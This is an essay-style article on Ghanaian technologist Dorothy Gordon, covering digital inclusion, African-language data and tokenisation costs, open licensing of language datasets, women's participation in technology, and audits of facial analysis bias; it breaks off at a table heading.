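# Dorothy Gordon on inclusion, gender and linguistic diversity in AI systems

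## Dorothy Gordon's work and her case for digital inclusion

Dorothy Gordon is a Ghanaian specialist in technology and development. She ran a technology training centre in Accra for over a decade, chaired a UNESCO programme on access to information, and has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa since at least 2019. Throughout, she has focused on who gets to use and shape digital technology. Her public record on AI is thin and consists mostly of talks, short quotations and biographies, so her own words need to be distinguished from what others have written about her.

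### From rural development to UNESCO

Gordon trained as a development economist at the University of Ghana and then the University of Sussex, and came to computers through rural development. At the UN Development Programme, she designed and ran the Africa 2000 network, which helped rural communities across the continent exchange their own technical knowledge. She also held UN posts in Zambia and India. While on leave from the UN, she worked in Ghana on telecentres, shared premises where people without their own computers could get online.

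In 2003 Gordon became the first head of the new Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT (information and communications technology) in Accra, where she stayed until 2016. The centre sold training and consulting, advised governments, and promoted open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. It also ran code camps and information-literacy courses for women, older people and rural youth. Gordon sat on the board of Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences that many authors use to share their work, and later joined its advisory council. *Dorothy Gordon*, her board biography there, credits her with a significant contribution to women's participation in science and technology while at the centre, but such biographies are usually favourable and this one gives no figures.

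Her best-known post was chair of the intergovernmental council of UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP). She no longer holds it, although Creative Commons and the Yidan Prize, in *Dorothy K. Gordon*, both give it in the present tense. Ambassador Salih Abdullah was chair in May 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (2026). Riseupp, a website that carries her biography, dates her term from 2018 to 2023. The early part of that is consistent with India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need*, which reports that the council's member states unanimously re-elected her on 2 March 2020 for 2020 and 2021. Riseupp is the only source for the 2023 end date.

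Gordon's post as chair of IFAP is weak evidence of her own opinions, because governments agreed on the programme's priorities, though she may share them. The International Publishers Association lists six in *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council*, including information ethics, accessibility and multilingualism.

### Training data, dataset bias and the ROAM principles

An AI model learns from training data, which consists of examples such as text, speech, images or records. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error over all the examples. A group with few examples has little effect on the average, so training does little to correct the model's mistakes about that group. Dataset bias is a skew like this in the training or test data that makes a system work worse for some groups or treat them unfairly.

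Skewed test data can hide the problem from a buyer. Suppose a diagnostic tool misdiagnoses 4% of city patients and 30% of rural patients, and 95% of test patients live in cities. The overall error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%, or 5.3%. The seller can truthfully advertise almost 95% accuracy, even though the tool is only 70% accurate for patients in a rural district that buys it.

UNESCO wrote the ROAM principles for the internet, before the current interest in AI. Under these principles, the internet should respect human rights (R), be open (O) and be accessible to all (A), and many stakeholders (M), such as governments, companies, civil society and users, should help govern it. Creative Commons and the Yidan Prize describe Gordon as a strong advocate of ROAM, and the Yidan Prize traces this to her earlier work on open licences. She also sits on the board of WSA, an awards body for digital projects,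 which lists the ethics and security of AI among her current interests, with a focus on inclusion and equity.

### The Montréal talk

On 28 May 2019 Gordon spoke in Montréal on AI and international development, hosted by Jean Lebel, president of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian body that funds research in poorer countries. According to *UNESCO's Dorothy Gordon*, AI4D's short summary of the talk, she emphasised AI's opportunities for the Global South and the need for countries to keep working together on its responsible use. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Development* (2019), from CORIM, the forum that organised the event, lists the topics as collaboration towards ethical AI, the state of skills, data and regulation in selected African countries, and whether African innovators can meet the continent's demand for "human-centred" AI.

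The points above are paraphrased. In the only sentence that both organisations quote from her, Gordon warns that the trouble with new technologies is "decision-makers with no ability to judge whether the technology they're being sold" will deliver. AI4D presents this as a lesson from how earlier technologies arrived in many developing countries.

Gordon's remark is more practical than most talk of AI ethics, and the diagnostic tool above shows why it matters. An official who sees only the headline accuracy has no reason to refuse the purchase. To catch the fault, someone in the ministry has to know to ask which patients were in the test and be able to insist on a new test with local patients. Her remark applies even in a country where everyone is online, because a ministry there could still lack people who can do this.

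### Why ethical AI might presuppose inclusion

Her warning about officials and her advocacy of ROAM both fit inside a larger argument, that AI cannot be ethical where much of the population lacks digital inclusion. Digital inclusion here means the practical ability to use digital technology: a connection, a device, skills, affordable prices, and content in a language one knows. The argument goes like this:

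1. Developers build models from data, and people who are offline leave little of it. The models therefore tend to work badly for them.
2. Governments, banks and hospitals apply the models to everybody, connected or not. A person who cannot see the record or reach the complaints page has little chance of contesting a decision.
3. People who are offline also miss the consultations in which governments and companies settle the rules for AI, so the rules tend to overlook them.
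4. A system that works worse for some people, offers them no remedy and gives them no say in its rules is not ethical. Ethical AI therefore needs digital inclusion.

This chain of reasoning is a reconstruction. None of its steps appears in the written record of the Montréal talk, where Gordon's premise concerned the competence of officials. The values of accessibility and participation come from her support for ROAM, but the causal claims about data and redress do not. The claim about data does appear in the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations warns that gaps in digital inclusion leave some populations underrepresented in AI systems and unable to benefit from them.

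### How many people are offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, put internet use at 36% of the population in Africa, 74% worldwide and around 90% in Europe and the Americas in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). For 2026, ITU (2026) put it at 76% worldwide and 32% in low-income countries. A year earlier, it had put the figure for low-income countries at 23%. The increase is too large to treat as one year's growth, since ITU also revises its estimates for past years. It is safe to conclude only that about a third of people in the poorest countries and in Africa are online.

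GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, gives a lower figure for internet use in Africa than ITU does. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). In the rest of the world the share is 66%, as Camara (2026) reported in *Fracture numérique*. ITU's 36% is higher partly because it also counts people who go online in other ways, such as on a borrowed phone. By GSMA's measure, 72% of Africans are not users, and nearly nine in ten of them (64 of the 72 percentage points) already live within reach of a signal. GSMA blames the price of devices, weak digital skills and a shortage of relevant local content. Price is a heavy barrier in ITU's data too. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan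 costs 6.1% of average national income per head, against an international target of 2%.

These numbers support the broad definition of inclusion, in which skills and language matter as much as network infrastructure, and show that the argument applies to most of a continent. They do not show that being offline causes the listed harms, so the reconstructed argument is weaker on this point than it looks.

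An internet connection helps people produce their own data, control what others hold on them, contest decisions and have a say in the rules, but it guarantees none of these, and some people manage without it. Clinics, schools, phone companies and identity registers all keep records on people who are offline. Those people lack control over these records, and they lack data they produced themselves, in their own words. Contesting a decision requires an official who will hear the complaint, and a district office or a radio phone-in can sometimes provide that better than a web form. Ghana's own strategy is a test case for who gets a say in the rules. The ministry's team held about 40 expert interviews and four workshops for the public sector. Traditional leaders contributed and did not need broadband to do so, while a market trader would not have been included even with a good smartphone.

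### Bad terms, and rules that cannot wait

One objection to putting inclusion first is that it can leave people worse off. Every new user is a new source of personal data, and if the law is weak, companies and the state can watch people they previously could not. Ghana's ministry lists surveillance of citizens among the risks of AI. It also lists low compliance with data privacy rules, and weak enforcement, among the country's current weaknesses. People who come online in the next few years will do so before these weaknesses are fixed. Even GSMA, whose members profit from new users, asks governments to enforce data protection and give people clear ways to complain, allAfrica reports.

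Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate harm, and reducing it can make surveillance worse. The ministry proposes GhanaChat, a language model for government, partly because civil servants who use foreign systems may send confidential information abroad. Developers would train it on data from various state agencies. Ghana would rely less on foreign firms, but the state could end up with many more of its citizens' records in one place.

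ROAM partly answers the objection because it puts human rights alongside accessibility, so access must also respect those rights. But ROAM's principles are not enforceable on their own, so the objection still holds wherever access grows faster than enforcement.

The other objection is that if "presupposes" means rules on AI must come after inclusion, the argument is wrong, because banks and ministries are buying AI systems now and inclusion will take many years. The ITU treats internet use as universal when it reaches 95% of the population. In the least developed countries the share was 34% in 2025, and the number of users was growing by 7.4% a year. Even if the share grew that fast every year, it would not reach 95% until about 2039, and population growth will push the date back.

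Nothing on record suggests that Gordon means this. Her Montréal topics included regulation alongside skills and data, and officials can learn to question a vendor this year. Only a modest version of the argument is defensible: rules should come now, but they will work poorly for people who are offline unless inclusion catches up.

### Isaac Wiafe's challenge

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, doubts that getting more Ghanaians to use AI is the right aim. In his 2026 inaugural lecture, *Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana*, he argued that AI will have limited value for the country unless people design it for local problems, as the University of Ghana reports in *AI Must Serve Ghana's Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*.

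Wiafe argues that Ghana has adopted one digital technology after another without getting all the economic and strategic benefit it could have, and that AI could make this worse if the country keeps relying on foreign systems and does not learn to build and govern its own. In his own research among minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors, shoemakers and other informal workers, many had heard of AI but very few understood how it could help their business. The university's report gives no sample sizes or percentages, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it fits GSMA's finding that a lack of skills and relevant content holds people back. Wiafe's last example is flooding, which AI can predict, but a prediction saves lives only if institutions act on it in time and people change what they do.

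Gordon and Wiafe agree on much. She warns about officials who cannot judge a product, and he warns about institutions that do not act on a forecast, so both see the bottleneck in people and organisations. He wants Ghana to invest in its own data, talent, shared computing and university research. She has long argued for strong local innovation built on open source, according to ICEGOV's *Dorothy Gordon*, a conference biography. They differ mostly in emphasis. In AI4D's summary, she stresses opportunity and international collaboration, while Wiafe stresses the danger of relying on systems that others control.

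He may overstate his objection. By his own account, Ghanaian students increasingly use generative AI for learning support and research, so they get some value from tools that nobody designed for Ghana. But his objection exposes a gap in the inclusion argument. A country could bring everyone online, remove the bias from every dataset, and still keep paying foreign firms for systems that do not address its main problems.

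### What Ghana has undertaken to do

Ghana starts from a fairly good position. GSMA now places it among ten African countries that combine stronger digital development with supportive policy, a group that had three members in 2024. The national AI strategy for 2025 to 2035 takes up much of what Gordon and Wiafe ask for, and the communication ministry thanks Gordon's former centre, among other institutions, for helping to inform it. The strategy's summary has 73 key recommendations under eight headings, and a new Responsible AI Authority is to carry them out.

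To improve access, the ministry recommends investment in the internet, innovation hubs outside Accra, a smaller gap between town and country, and AI training that includes disabled people and informal workers. It puts 4G penetration at 41% in rural areas and 88% in urban ones. Its firmest infrastructure target, however, is for computing power, at 10²¹ operations per second by 2027. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, manages roughly 10¹⁵, so the target would require about a million of them, which makes it hard to treat as a realistic plan.

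Languages fare better in the ministry's recommendations, which include datasets in local languages (listed twice), a centre of excellence for language technology, and help with digitising oral histories. The ministry also proposes grants for people who create and label Ghanaian data, with a goal of one trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by 2030.

Only half a line of the 73 recommendations concerns women. "Gender inclusion" appears once, with no numerical target or deadline, in an item on AI education that also covers practical training and links between universities and industry.

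## African languages and open data for AI

On 10 November 2020 Gordon opened an online session on African-language datasets at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The forum's programme, *Data to Inclusion* (2020), lists UNESCO and the German development agency GIZ among the organisers. Her words are recorded in the forum's *Exploring the future of endangered languages in cyberspace* (2020), a set of live captions with some transcription errors.

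### Gordon's remarks in 2020

Gordon spoke as chair of IFAP and first described the programme's work on multilingualism. She then said that, "as an African", she was concerned that many parents on the continent do not speak their own languages to their children, in the hope of improving the children's chances of a job and a more sophisticated life. She believed this was affecting brain development, since speaking to a child "in a very limited vocabulary" has a huge impact on cognition.

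Digital Watch's *Data to inclusion* (2020), a summary of the session, reports her as saying that the limited vocabulary is in English or another European language. That detail is not in the transcript, where she attributes the harm to poor speech in any language. By the transcript's account, a parent who speaks English to a child might do harm if they know only a few hundred words of it, but not if they are fluent.

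Gordon cited no research. It is hard to doubt that a parent with few words in a language can pass on only those, though many children also hear grandparents, neighbours and playmates. The claim of damage to thinking in general goes much further and is harder to test. Families that switch to English probably also differ from others in income, schooling and where they live, so a simple comparison of their children would prove little. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan AI researcher at the same session, attributed the loss of mother tongues to city life, where people use English or Kiswahili across ethnic lines. Kiswahili is an African language with a full vocabulary, so a child in Nairobi can lose a parent's mother tongue without hearing impoverished speech.

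Later in the session Gordon made a case for African-language technology that does not depend on the claim about children. She pointed out that most people conduct most of their business in African languages and move between places with different languages. She therefore wanted machine translation between African languages, as well as between each of them and a colonial language. She asked for courses in computational linguistics at African universities, so that linguists and computer scientists would understand each other's fields. She was also worried that most of the researchers were men, and wanted women to drive the work at every level.

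Gordon is also involved with African languages outside UNESCO. According to the Yidan Prize, she serves on the board or an award jury of the Kasahorow Foundation, an African-language group.

### Why models fail in low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech for training AI, however many people speak it. One example is Twi, a language of Ghana's Akan people. *English-Twi Parallel Corpus for Machine Translation* (2021) describes it as the most widely spoken of at least 75 Ghanaian languages, with about 20 million native speakers by some estimates. Yet the main Twi text collection listed in *Massive vs. Curated Word Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages* (2019) had only 13.6 million tokens and was marked as noisy. The Ghanaian government's goal of one trillion tokens is more than 70,000 times that size.

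The shortage affects the whole continent. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages that developers use to train AI models. Of its more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English, 13.3% are in Russian and less than 0.5% are in African languages. The African-language documents are also unevenly distributed, with Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans accounting for the most.

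The available text covers a narrow range. Joyce Nabende, a computer scientist at Makerere University in Uganda, told the 2020 session that the oldest source for Ugandan languages is the Bible, whose language is quite unlike how people write and speak now. A model trained on such text can miss important everyday words. Cheney (2025), in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*, describes a South African team building a chatbot about HIV for girls and women. The team found that language models did not recognise a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men, so a girl who used it might have got wrong or irrelevant advice.

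Speech recognition requires recordings paired with transcripts, which are scarcer than text. Nabende's group wanted to search Ugandan radio for mentions of crop pests and diseases, because many rural people air their views there. The group had to negotiate a licence with a station and then transcribe the recordings, which was slow.

Transcribers also have to decide how to write what they hear. Spelling varies between regions. Yorùbá uses accents to mark tone, which readers need to tell words apart, but Siminyu pointed out that some African languages lack a keyboard for their special characters. Twi is also tonal, but its standard spelling omits tone, so words that differ only in tone are spelled the same and a speech synthesiser has to infer the right one from context. People also switch languages mid-conversation, and Ugandans have their own variety of English, "Uglish". Software designed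 for one language at a time will garble such speech.

Siminyu argued that data is only part of the problem. Writers need an audience, translators need dictionaries, and whoever checks a model's output should know the language. If nobody on the team does, developers rely on automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference version, and they never learn which mistakes matter to speakers. She also said that some linguists have unpublished dictionaries that computer scientists have never heard of, which is a good argument for the university courses Gordon wanted.

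### What Twi costs in tokens

Developers build a language model's fixed list of tokens from sequences that appear often in a sample of text. The sample is mostly English and a few other languages, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while many Twi words take several.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured tokens per word in sentences professionally translated into each language. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per word for English and 1.91 for Twi, or 1.57 times as many.

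Companies charge for their models by the token. At the prices Somide used, a service that receives 1,000 words and returns 1,000 words, a million times a month, costs $182,669 a year in English and $286,002 in Twi. The Twi answers also take 57% longer to generate. A model that can handle 128,000 tokens at once has room for 105,108 English words but only 67,132 Twi words, so it loses the start of a long conversation sooner in Twi.

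These figures compare equal numbers of words, although Somide presents them as the cost of expressing the same meaning. If a Twi translation needs 10% more words than the English original, the true ratio is about 1.73, and if it needs 10% fewer, the ratio is about 1.41. The difference is bigger for isiZulu, which often expresses in one word what English says in several, so its published ratio of 2.26 is probably too high.

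Developers can reduce the tokenisation penalty. Amharic, which has its own script, takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many with the tokeniser of Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

### How far the gap has narrowed

The broadest test is AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets, according to McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*. A shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, has seven tasks in 14 African languages, not including Twi. The tasks include reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and translation. The table gives average scores out of 100 from Azime and colleagues.

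| Model | English | 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The two Gemma models give the fairest measure of progress between generations because they come from the same company and are the same size. The gap fell by about ten points from the older model to the newer one. The African score for working out what a user wants rose from 31.4 to 55.2, but the score for translating from English or French into African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. GPT-4.1 is 3.4 points worse in African languages at working out what a user wants and 22.5 points worse at mathematics.

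All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. An average this high leaves much less room for a gap between languages than there used to be. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed five Claude models on an earlier translated version of the exam. In Yoruba, the best of them reached only 78.9% of its English score, and the worst reached 46.1%.

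Like the diagnostic tool's overall accuracy, this average can hide some poor results. If 39 of the 42 languages scored 95%, the other three could average 81% and the overall average would still be 94%. The gap has clearly narrowed, but the overall average does not show how much of it remains in any one African language.

Exam questions translated from English also test little local knowledge. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models on questions about African culture, and every model did worse in African languages than in English. Translation alone would not fix this, because the models also did poorly on the cultural questions in English, according to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*. AfroBench-Lite's translation task starts from English or French, so it does not measure translation from one African language into another, which Gordon asked for in 2020.

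Open models, which developers can download and run on their own machines, have performed worse in African languages than the best closed models. On *IrokoBench*, an earlier test in 17 African languages, the best open model reached 63% of GPT-4o's performance.

### African Next Voices and the donors

African Next Voices is a project to record African speech for training speech recognition. The Gates Foundation provides most of the money and Meta provides some of the rest. Three of its researchers describe it in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). Teams work on 17 languages: five in Kenya, including Kikuyu, Dholuo and Somali; five through Data Science Nigeria, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba; and seven in South Africa, including isiZulu and Setswana. Twi is not among the 17. The teams record both read and spontaneous speech about health, farming, money and daily life, and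 they pay the speakers and get their consent. The dataset is thought to be the largest of African languages for AI so far, though the article does not give its size in hours or its cost.

Mozilla's Common Voice, to which volunteers donate recordings, gives an idea of how thinly such collections are spread. It has more than 30,000 hours in more than 180 languages, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), or very roughly 170 hours per language. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language.)

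At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Gates Foundation and other donors, including Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, pledged $10 million for African languages. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years. At that rate, the pledge would pay for about eight languages. The US development agency, USAID, belonged to the donors' group until the US government dismantled the agency.

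Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) records further promises made at a summit session in February 2026. David Lammy, the UK's deputy prime minister, announced support for AI in more than 40 African languages and for a public computing cluster at the University of Cape Town. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a volunteer research network, aims to build tools in 50 of the most spoken languages. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced Lingua Africa, an open call for projects worth millions of pounds, though the exact sum is unspecified. These targets should not be added together, because many of the same donors back them and the languages probably overlap.

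Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation gave the economic reason for donors to step in: companies invest in English and Mandarin because those languages are profitable. But donors also have to choose which languages to support. In 2020 Gordon warned against "introducing new divides" by attending to some languages and leaving others behind, which fairly describes what is happening. Azime and colleagues put all but 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages in their lowest category of readiness for AI safety testing, mostly because a standard translation test does not include them.

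Starting with the most widely spoken languages still makes sense if the aim is to reach as many people as possible with limited money. Gordon proposed that each project document its methods so that speakers of the next language could copy them. This saves the next group from repeating old mistakes, but the group still needs funding for its recordings.

### Who should control the data

Gordon told the forum she was sure that everything in UNESCO's dataset project "is being licensed openly". In the same speech she repeated a slogan from the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, "nothing for us without us". The two can conflict, because an open licence lets anyone use, change and share data without asking the people it came from.

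Openness serves companies, but it also protects communities from researchers. Subhashish Panigrahi, an Indian filmmaker who documents endangered languages, told the session that academics often fail to release their work under open licences, so speakers can face copyright restrictions on recordings of their own language. Openness also lets people with no money get started. By late 2020, Masakhane's volunteers, from 30 African countries, had published 47 translation models for 35 African languages and made all their code and data free to use. They could hardly have done this if each volunteer had needed a contract for each dataset.

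Nabende was willing to let the big companies benefit too. She cited an article that blamed Google's poor Kiswahili translations on how little Kiswahili there is online, and concluded that researchers should release as much data as they can. Google does not use data up by training on it, and a farmer who gets a good translation is better off even if Google makes a profit. Closed commercial models have also been the best at African languages, so withholding data from their makers could deprive speakers of the tools that work best.

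Critics reply that giving everyone permission to use the data does little for people who lack the means to use it. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit, warned in Cheney's article that without trained AI practitioners in Africa, Big Tech could become the main user of these datasets, with little benefit to local communities. Computing power is also far more expensive for African researchers than for German or British ones, according to a study that Canada's International Development Research Centre presented at the 2026 summit. A large company could therefore turn open recordings into a product before a local start-up can, and sell it to the people who were recorded. The start-up would lose income that might have paid for the next dataset.

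Much of this dispute is about CC0, a legal tool people use to waive their rights in a work as far as the law allows. A company that uses CC0 recordings does not have to credit or pay anyone or share its improvements, and contributors cannot revoke the waiver. Participants at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum heard of an "awakening and sentiment change among the language communities" over such terms.

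According to Digital Watch's summary under the same title, Melissa Omino, a speaker there, argued that consent is not enough. She distinguished the communities that keep a language alive from those that make datasets. A dataset's makers can agree to give it away even though most of the language's speakers had no say. Omino wants communities to own the data and decide what they get in return, which is often a lasting benefit rather than cash.

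Several arrangements lie between CC0 and a closed archive. An attribution licence requires users to credit the source. A share-alike licence also requires anyone who publishes an adapted dataset to do so on the same terms, though it is unsettled whether a model trained on the data counts as an adaptation. Omino presented a newer option, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). The African Next Voices researchers also mention it, along with a framework called Esethu. A community that wants something back can set different terms for different users, such as free use for a local university and a negotiated return from a multinational. Despite the licence's name, data on such terms is not open data in the strict sense, because not everyone may use it freely.

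Deshni Govender, another speaker, looked to law instead of licences. Her model was the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, share the benefits with the country that provided the resources. She also pointed out that extraction happens within countries, where a university in the capital can exploit a rural community much as a foreign company can.

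Control also has practical problems. It is hard to prove that a company trained a model on particular recordings. Twi has millions of speakers in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, and no single body could plausibly negotiate for all of them. A company that has to pay for data in a small language may leave that language out.

The best policy probably depends on the material. These objections do not apply to Gordon's call for open methods, since publishing a guide to building a dataset takes nothing from anyone. Dictionaries and test sets are also good candidates for release, because small teams need them most. But a voice recording identifies a person, and nobody can recall it once it is public, so speakers have good reason to want stricter terms than CC0. Even strict terms will not produce local products unless local people have the skills and computers to build them. Stewart's answer to extraction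 was to train more African AI practitioners, which is close to what Gordon asked universities to do in 2020.

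## Women's participation and bias against Africans in AI systems

Gordon told the 2020 forum that women should drive African-language research at every level, which is one of her few recorded remarks about women building AI. She has a much longer record on women as students, traders and users of technology. Creative Commons and WSA both describe her as a feminist and a pan-Africanist, and WSA lists gender among her current concerns. These descriptions come from third-person biographies, though people often supply or approve such biographies themselves.

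### Training women at the Kofi Annan Centre

GhanaWeb (2014) reported after an interview with Gordon that bringing more women into ICT was the most serious challenge facing Ghana's ICT institutions. That wording is the reporter's. In her quoted remarks, Gordon urged people to give their children enough exposure to these technologies because "your children's jobs are going to be ICT related".

The centre ran short workshops for women at universities and polytechnics. More than 50 student leaders attended a trial in Accra, and the organisers planned to train nearly 1,000 women nationwide, according to Daily Post's *AITI-KACE to build capacity of women in tertiary institutions in ICT*. The organisers said the trial had led to a few new businesses. In Sunyani, Gordon told 100 female students that they would struggle to find good jobs without ICT skills, according to Daily Post's *Kofi Annan Centre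 of Excellence organises ICT training for female students*. A workshop in Tamale in 2014 drew 120 participants from six institutions, according to Modern Ghana (2014).

These attendance figures do not show what the women did afterwards. The workshops mainly taught women to use technology, covering social media, online safety, Skype and a bookmarking site called Delicious. These skills might help someone run a business but would not prepare her to build an AI model.

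The centre moved closer to AI after Gordon left. In 2023 it helped train 100 women in data analytics for a week, choosing them from over 3,000 applicants, as Osisiadan (2023) reported in *GI-KACE partner Glovo to train 100 women in data analytics*. Gordon had worried in Sunyani that female students had no interest in ICT, but by 2023 far more women wanted this training than there were places.

### Gordon's chapter on mobile money

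Gordon's fullest text on women and technology is a chapter on Ghana for WSA's 2024 review of digital development. In *Stability and Innovation*, she argues that mobile money has done more than any other digital tool to empower Ghanaians. Mobile money lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account. Women run much of Ghana's informal business, and she writes that they have taken up mobile money enthusiastically. It helps them sell to customers further away and keep their earnings safe. Customers of different phone companies can also pay one another, which makes it more useful to traders.

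She criticizes the government's taxes on digital services, above all the levy on electronic transfers introduced in 2022. She cites a study by Paul Takyi, of Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, which found that the levy cut the value of mobile money transactions by about 47% and their number by 24%. If both figures are right, the average transaction shrank by about 30%. Takyi found that the effects faded, and Ghana repealed the levy in 2025. Gordon does not split the figures by sex, so they do not show whether women traders lost more than men.

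Gordon admits that women's part in Ghana's digital economy is "not well documented", though she is confident that the number of female technology entrepreneurs is rising. She describes several barriers. More men than women own and manage phones. Ghana's statistical service estimated in 2022 that over 8 million people above the age of six were functionally illiterate, most of them women, and online government services rarely offer audio in local languages. Families steer clever girls towards medicine, law and education, so she wants more outreach to parents, which is similar to what she said in 2014. Online abuse also discourages women from standing for office.

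None of the chapter's four closing recommendations mentions women. Gordon asks for a digital policy that covers all of government, with a national literacy campaign; funding for content in local languages and English; public education about platforms and data; and better internet infrastructure. Some of these would help women more than men, such as a literacy campaign that reached people who cannot read. But she sets no target for women's phone ownership or their share of technology jobs, although she identifies both as problems.

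The chapter also shows that women can benefit from a service they have no control over. Gordon praises Glovo, a Spanish delivery company, for helping small caterers reach customers in the cities. Glovo closed its Ghanaian service in May 2024. Gordon complains that the big technology platforms mine users' data for free and pay no tax on their local earnings, but she does not discuss what happens to a caterer when a platform leaves.

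Gordon returned to women's access at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Transformative digital inclusion* (2024), she said that "the face of poverty has always been female" and that failing to get women online makes their poverty worse. She wanted governments to measure meaningful access rather than just count SIM cards. Another speaker's figures for Brazil support her point. About 90% of both men and women there use the internet, but only 28% of men and 17% of women have devices and connections that are good and affordable enough to get much out of it, according to the captions in IGF's *Transformative digital inclusion* (2024).

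In the talk, Gordon advised that programmes for women who are still offline should start from something the women already want, such as help with their children's schooling or with selling online, because "They are so busy. We cannot afford to waste their time." She mentioned AI only as something that makes misinformation easier to spread. The moderator, Xianhong Hu of UNESCO, raised the shortage of women in AI development. Neither the chapter nor the talk deals with biased datasets.

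### Why more women should build AI

People give several reasons for wanting more women in AI, often without distinguishing between them. UN Women quotes Natacha Sangwa, a Rwandan student, who noticed that men develop most AI and that the training data is mostly about men. The organisation then warns that a lack of diverse perspectives will lead to biased decisions about jobs, credit and health care. But the gender of a team's members doesn't determine whether they train a model on balanced data.

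It helps to separate three claims:

- Women should have a fair share of the jobs and income that AI creates.
- Diverse teams notice failures that other teams miss.
- Diverse teams build less biased systems.

Employment figures and a view about fairness are enough to support the claim about jobs. That claim would hold even if women and men wrote the same software. To test whether diverse teams notice more, researchers would have to give different teams the same faulty system and count the faults each finds. To test the claim about less biased systems, they would have to compare what different people build under the same conditions.

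### Women's share of the work and of internet use

Women made up less than a third of the people with AI skills on LinkedIn in 2025, as Down To Earth's *AI risks deepening gender gaps in workforce, warns World Economic Forum* reported. The gap had narrowed since 2018 in 74 of 75 economies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025). LinkedIn calculates these shares from members' profiles, so if women are less likely than men to list their AI skills, women's true share is higher.

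In the United States, women accounted for 26% of AI hires in 2025, compared with 50% of hires in other occupations, according to LinkedIn research reported by TelcoNews. Their share is lower in some of the best-paid jobs. They hold 18% of "member of technical staff" jobs, which pay roughly $245,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026).

The data for Africa are much poorer. GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026) draws on job advertisements, academic publications, more than 27,000 software repositories, a survey of experts, and interviews. It counts over 5,300 African AI publications in 2025, and Ghana is among the five leading countries. The summary gives no figures by sex, which is not surprising, because job advertisements and repositories do not normally record it. For Ghana, My Liberty News puts women's share of technology jobs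 at 17%, but names no source. These figures do not show whether African women are catching up in AI.

Internet use is better measured. ITU compiles its figures from national household surveys and estimates them for countries without a recent survey. In Africa, 31% of women and 40% of men were online in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reports a parity score, the women's percentage divided by the men's, of 0.78, up from 0.70 in 2019. ITU counts a score between 0.98 and 1.02 as parity. If Africa kept improving at the same pace, it would reach parity in about 2040.

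GSMA finds a similar gap in mobile internet use. Women in Sub-Saharan Africa were 26% less likely than men to use it in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). ITU's figures imply a gap of about 22%.

These gaps also affect training data, though perhaps less than one would expect. If Africa has as many women as men, ITU's percentages make women about 44% of its internet users. That is a real shortfall, but a small one compared with the general shortage of text in African languages. Even if women were half of all users, a model trained on web pages would have little African-language text by women to learn from. Women may also write less than 44% of what African users post online.

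### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known evidence of bias against African faces is *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose parents are Ghanaian, and the Ethiopian-born researcher Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini had earlier found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. The study tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The systems had to classify each face as male or female, not identify the person. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and compared the error rates.

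Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The last column of the table gives their results for darker-skinned women; the other columns are from 2018.

| System | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
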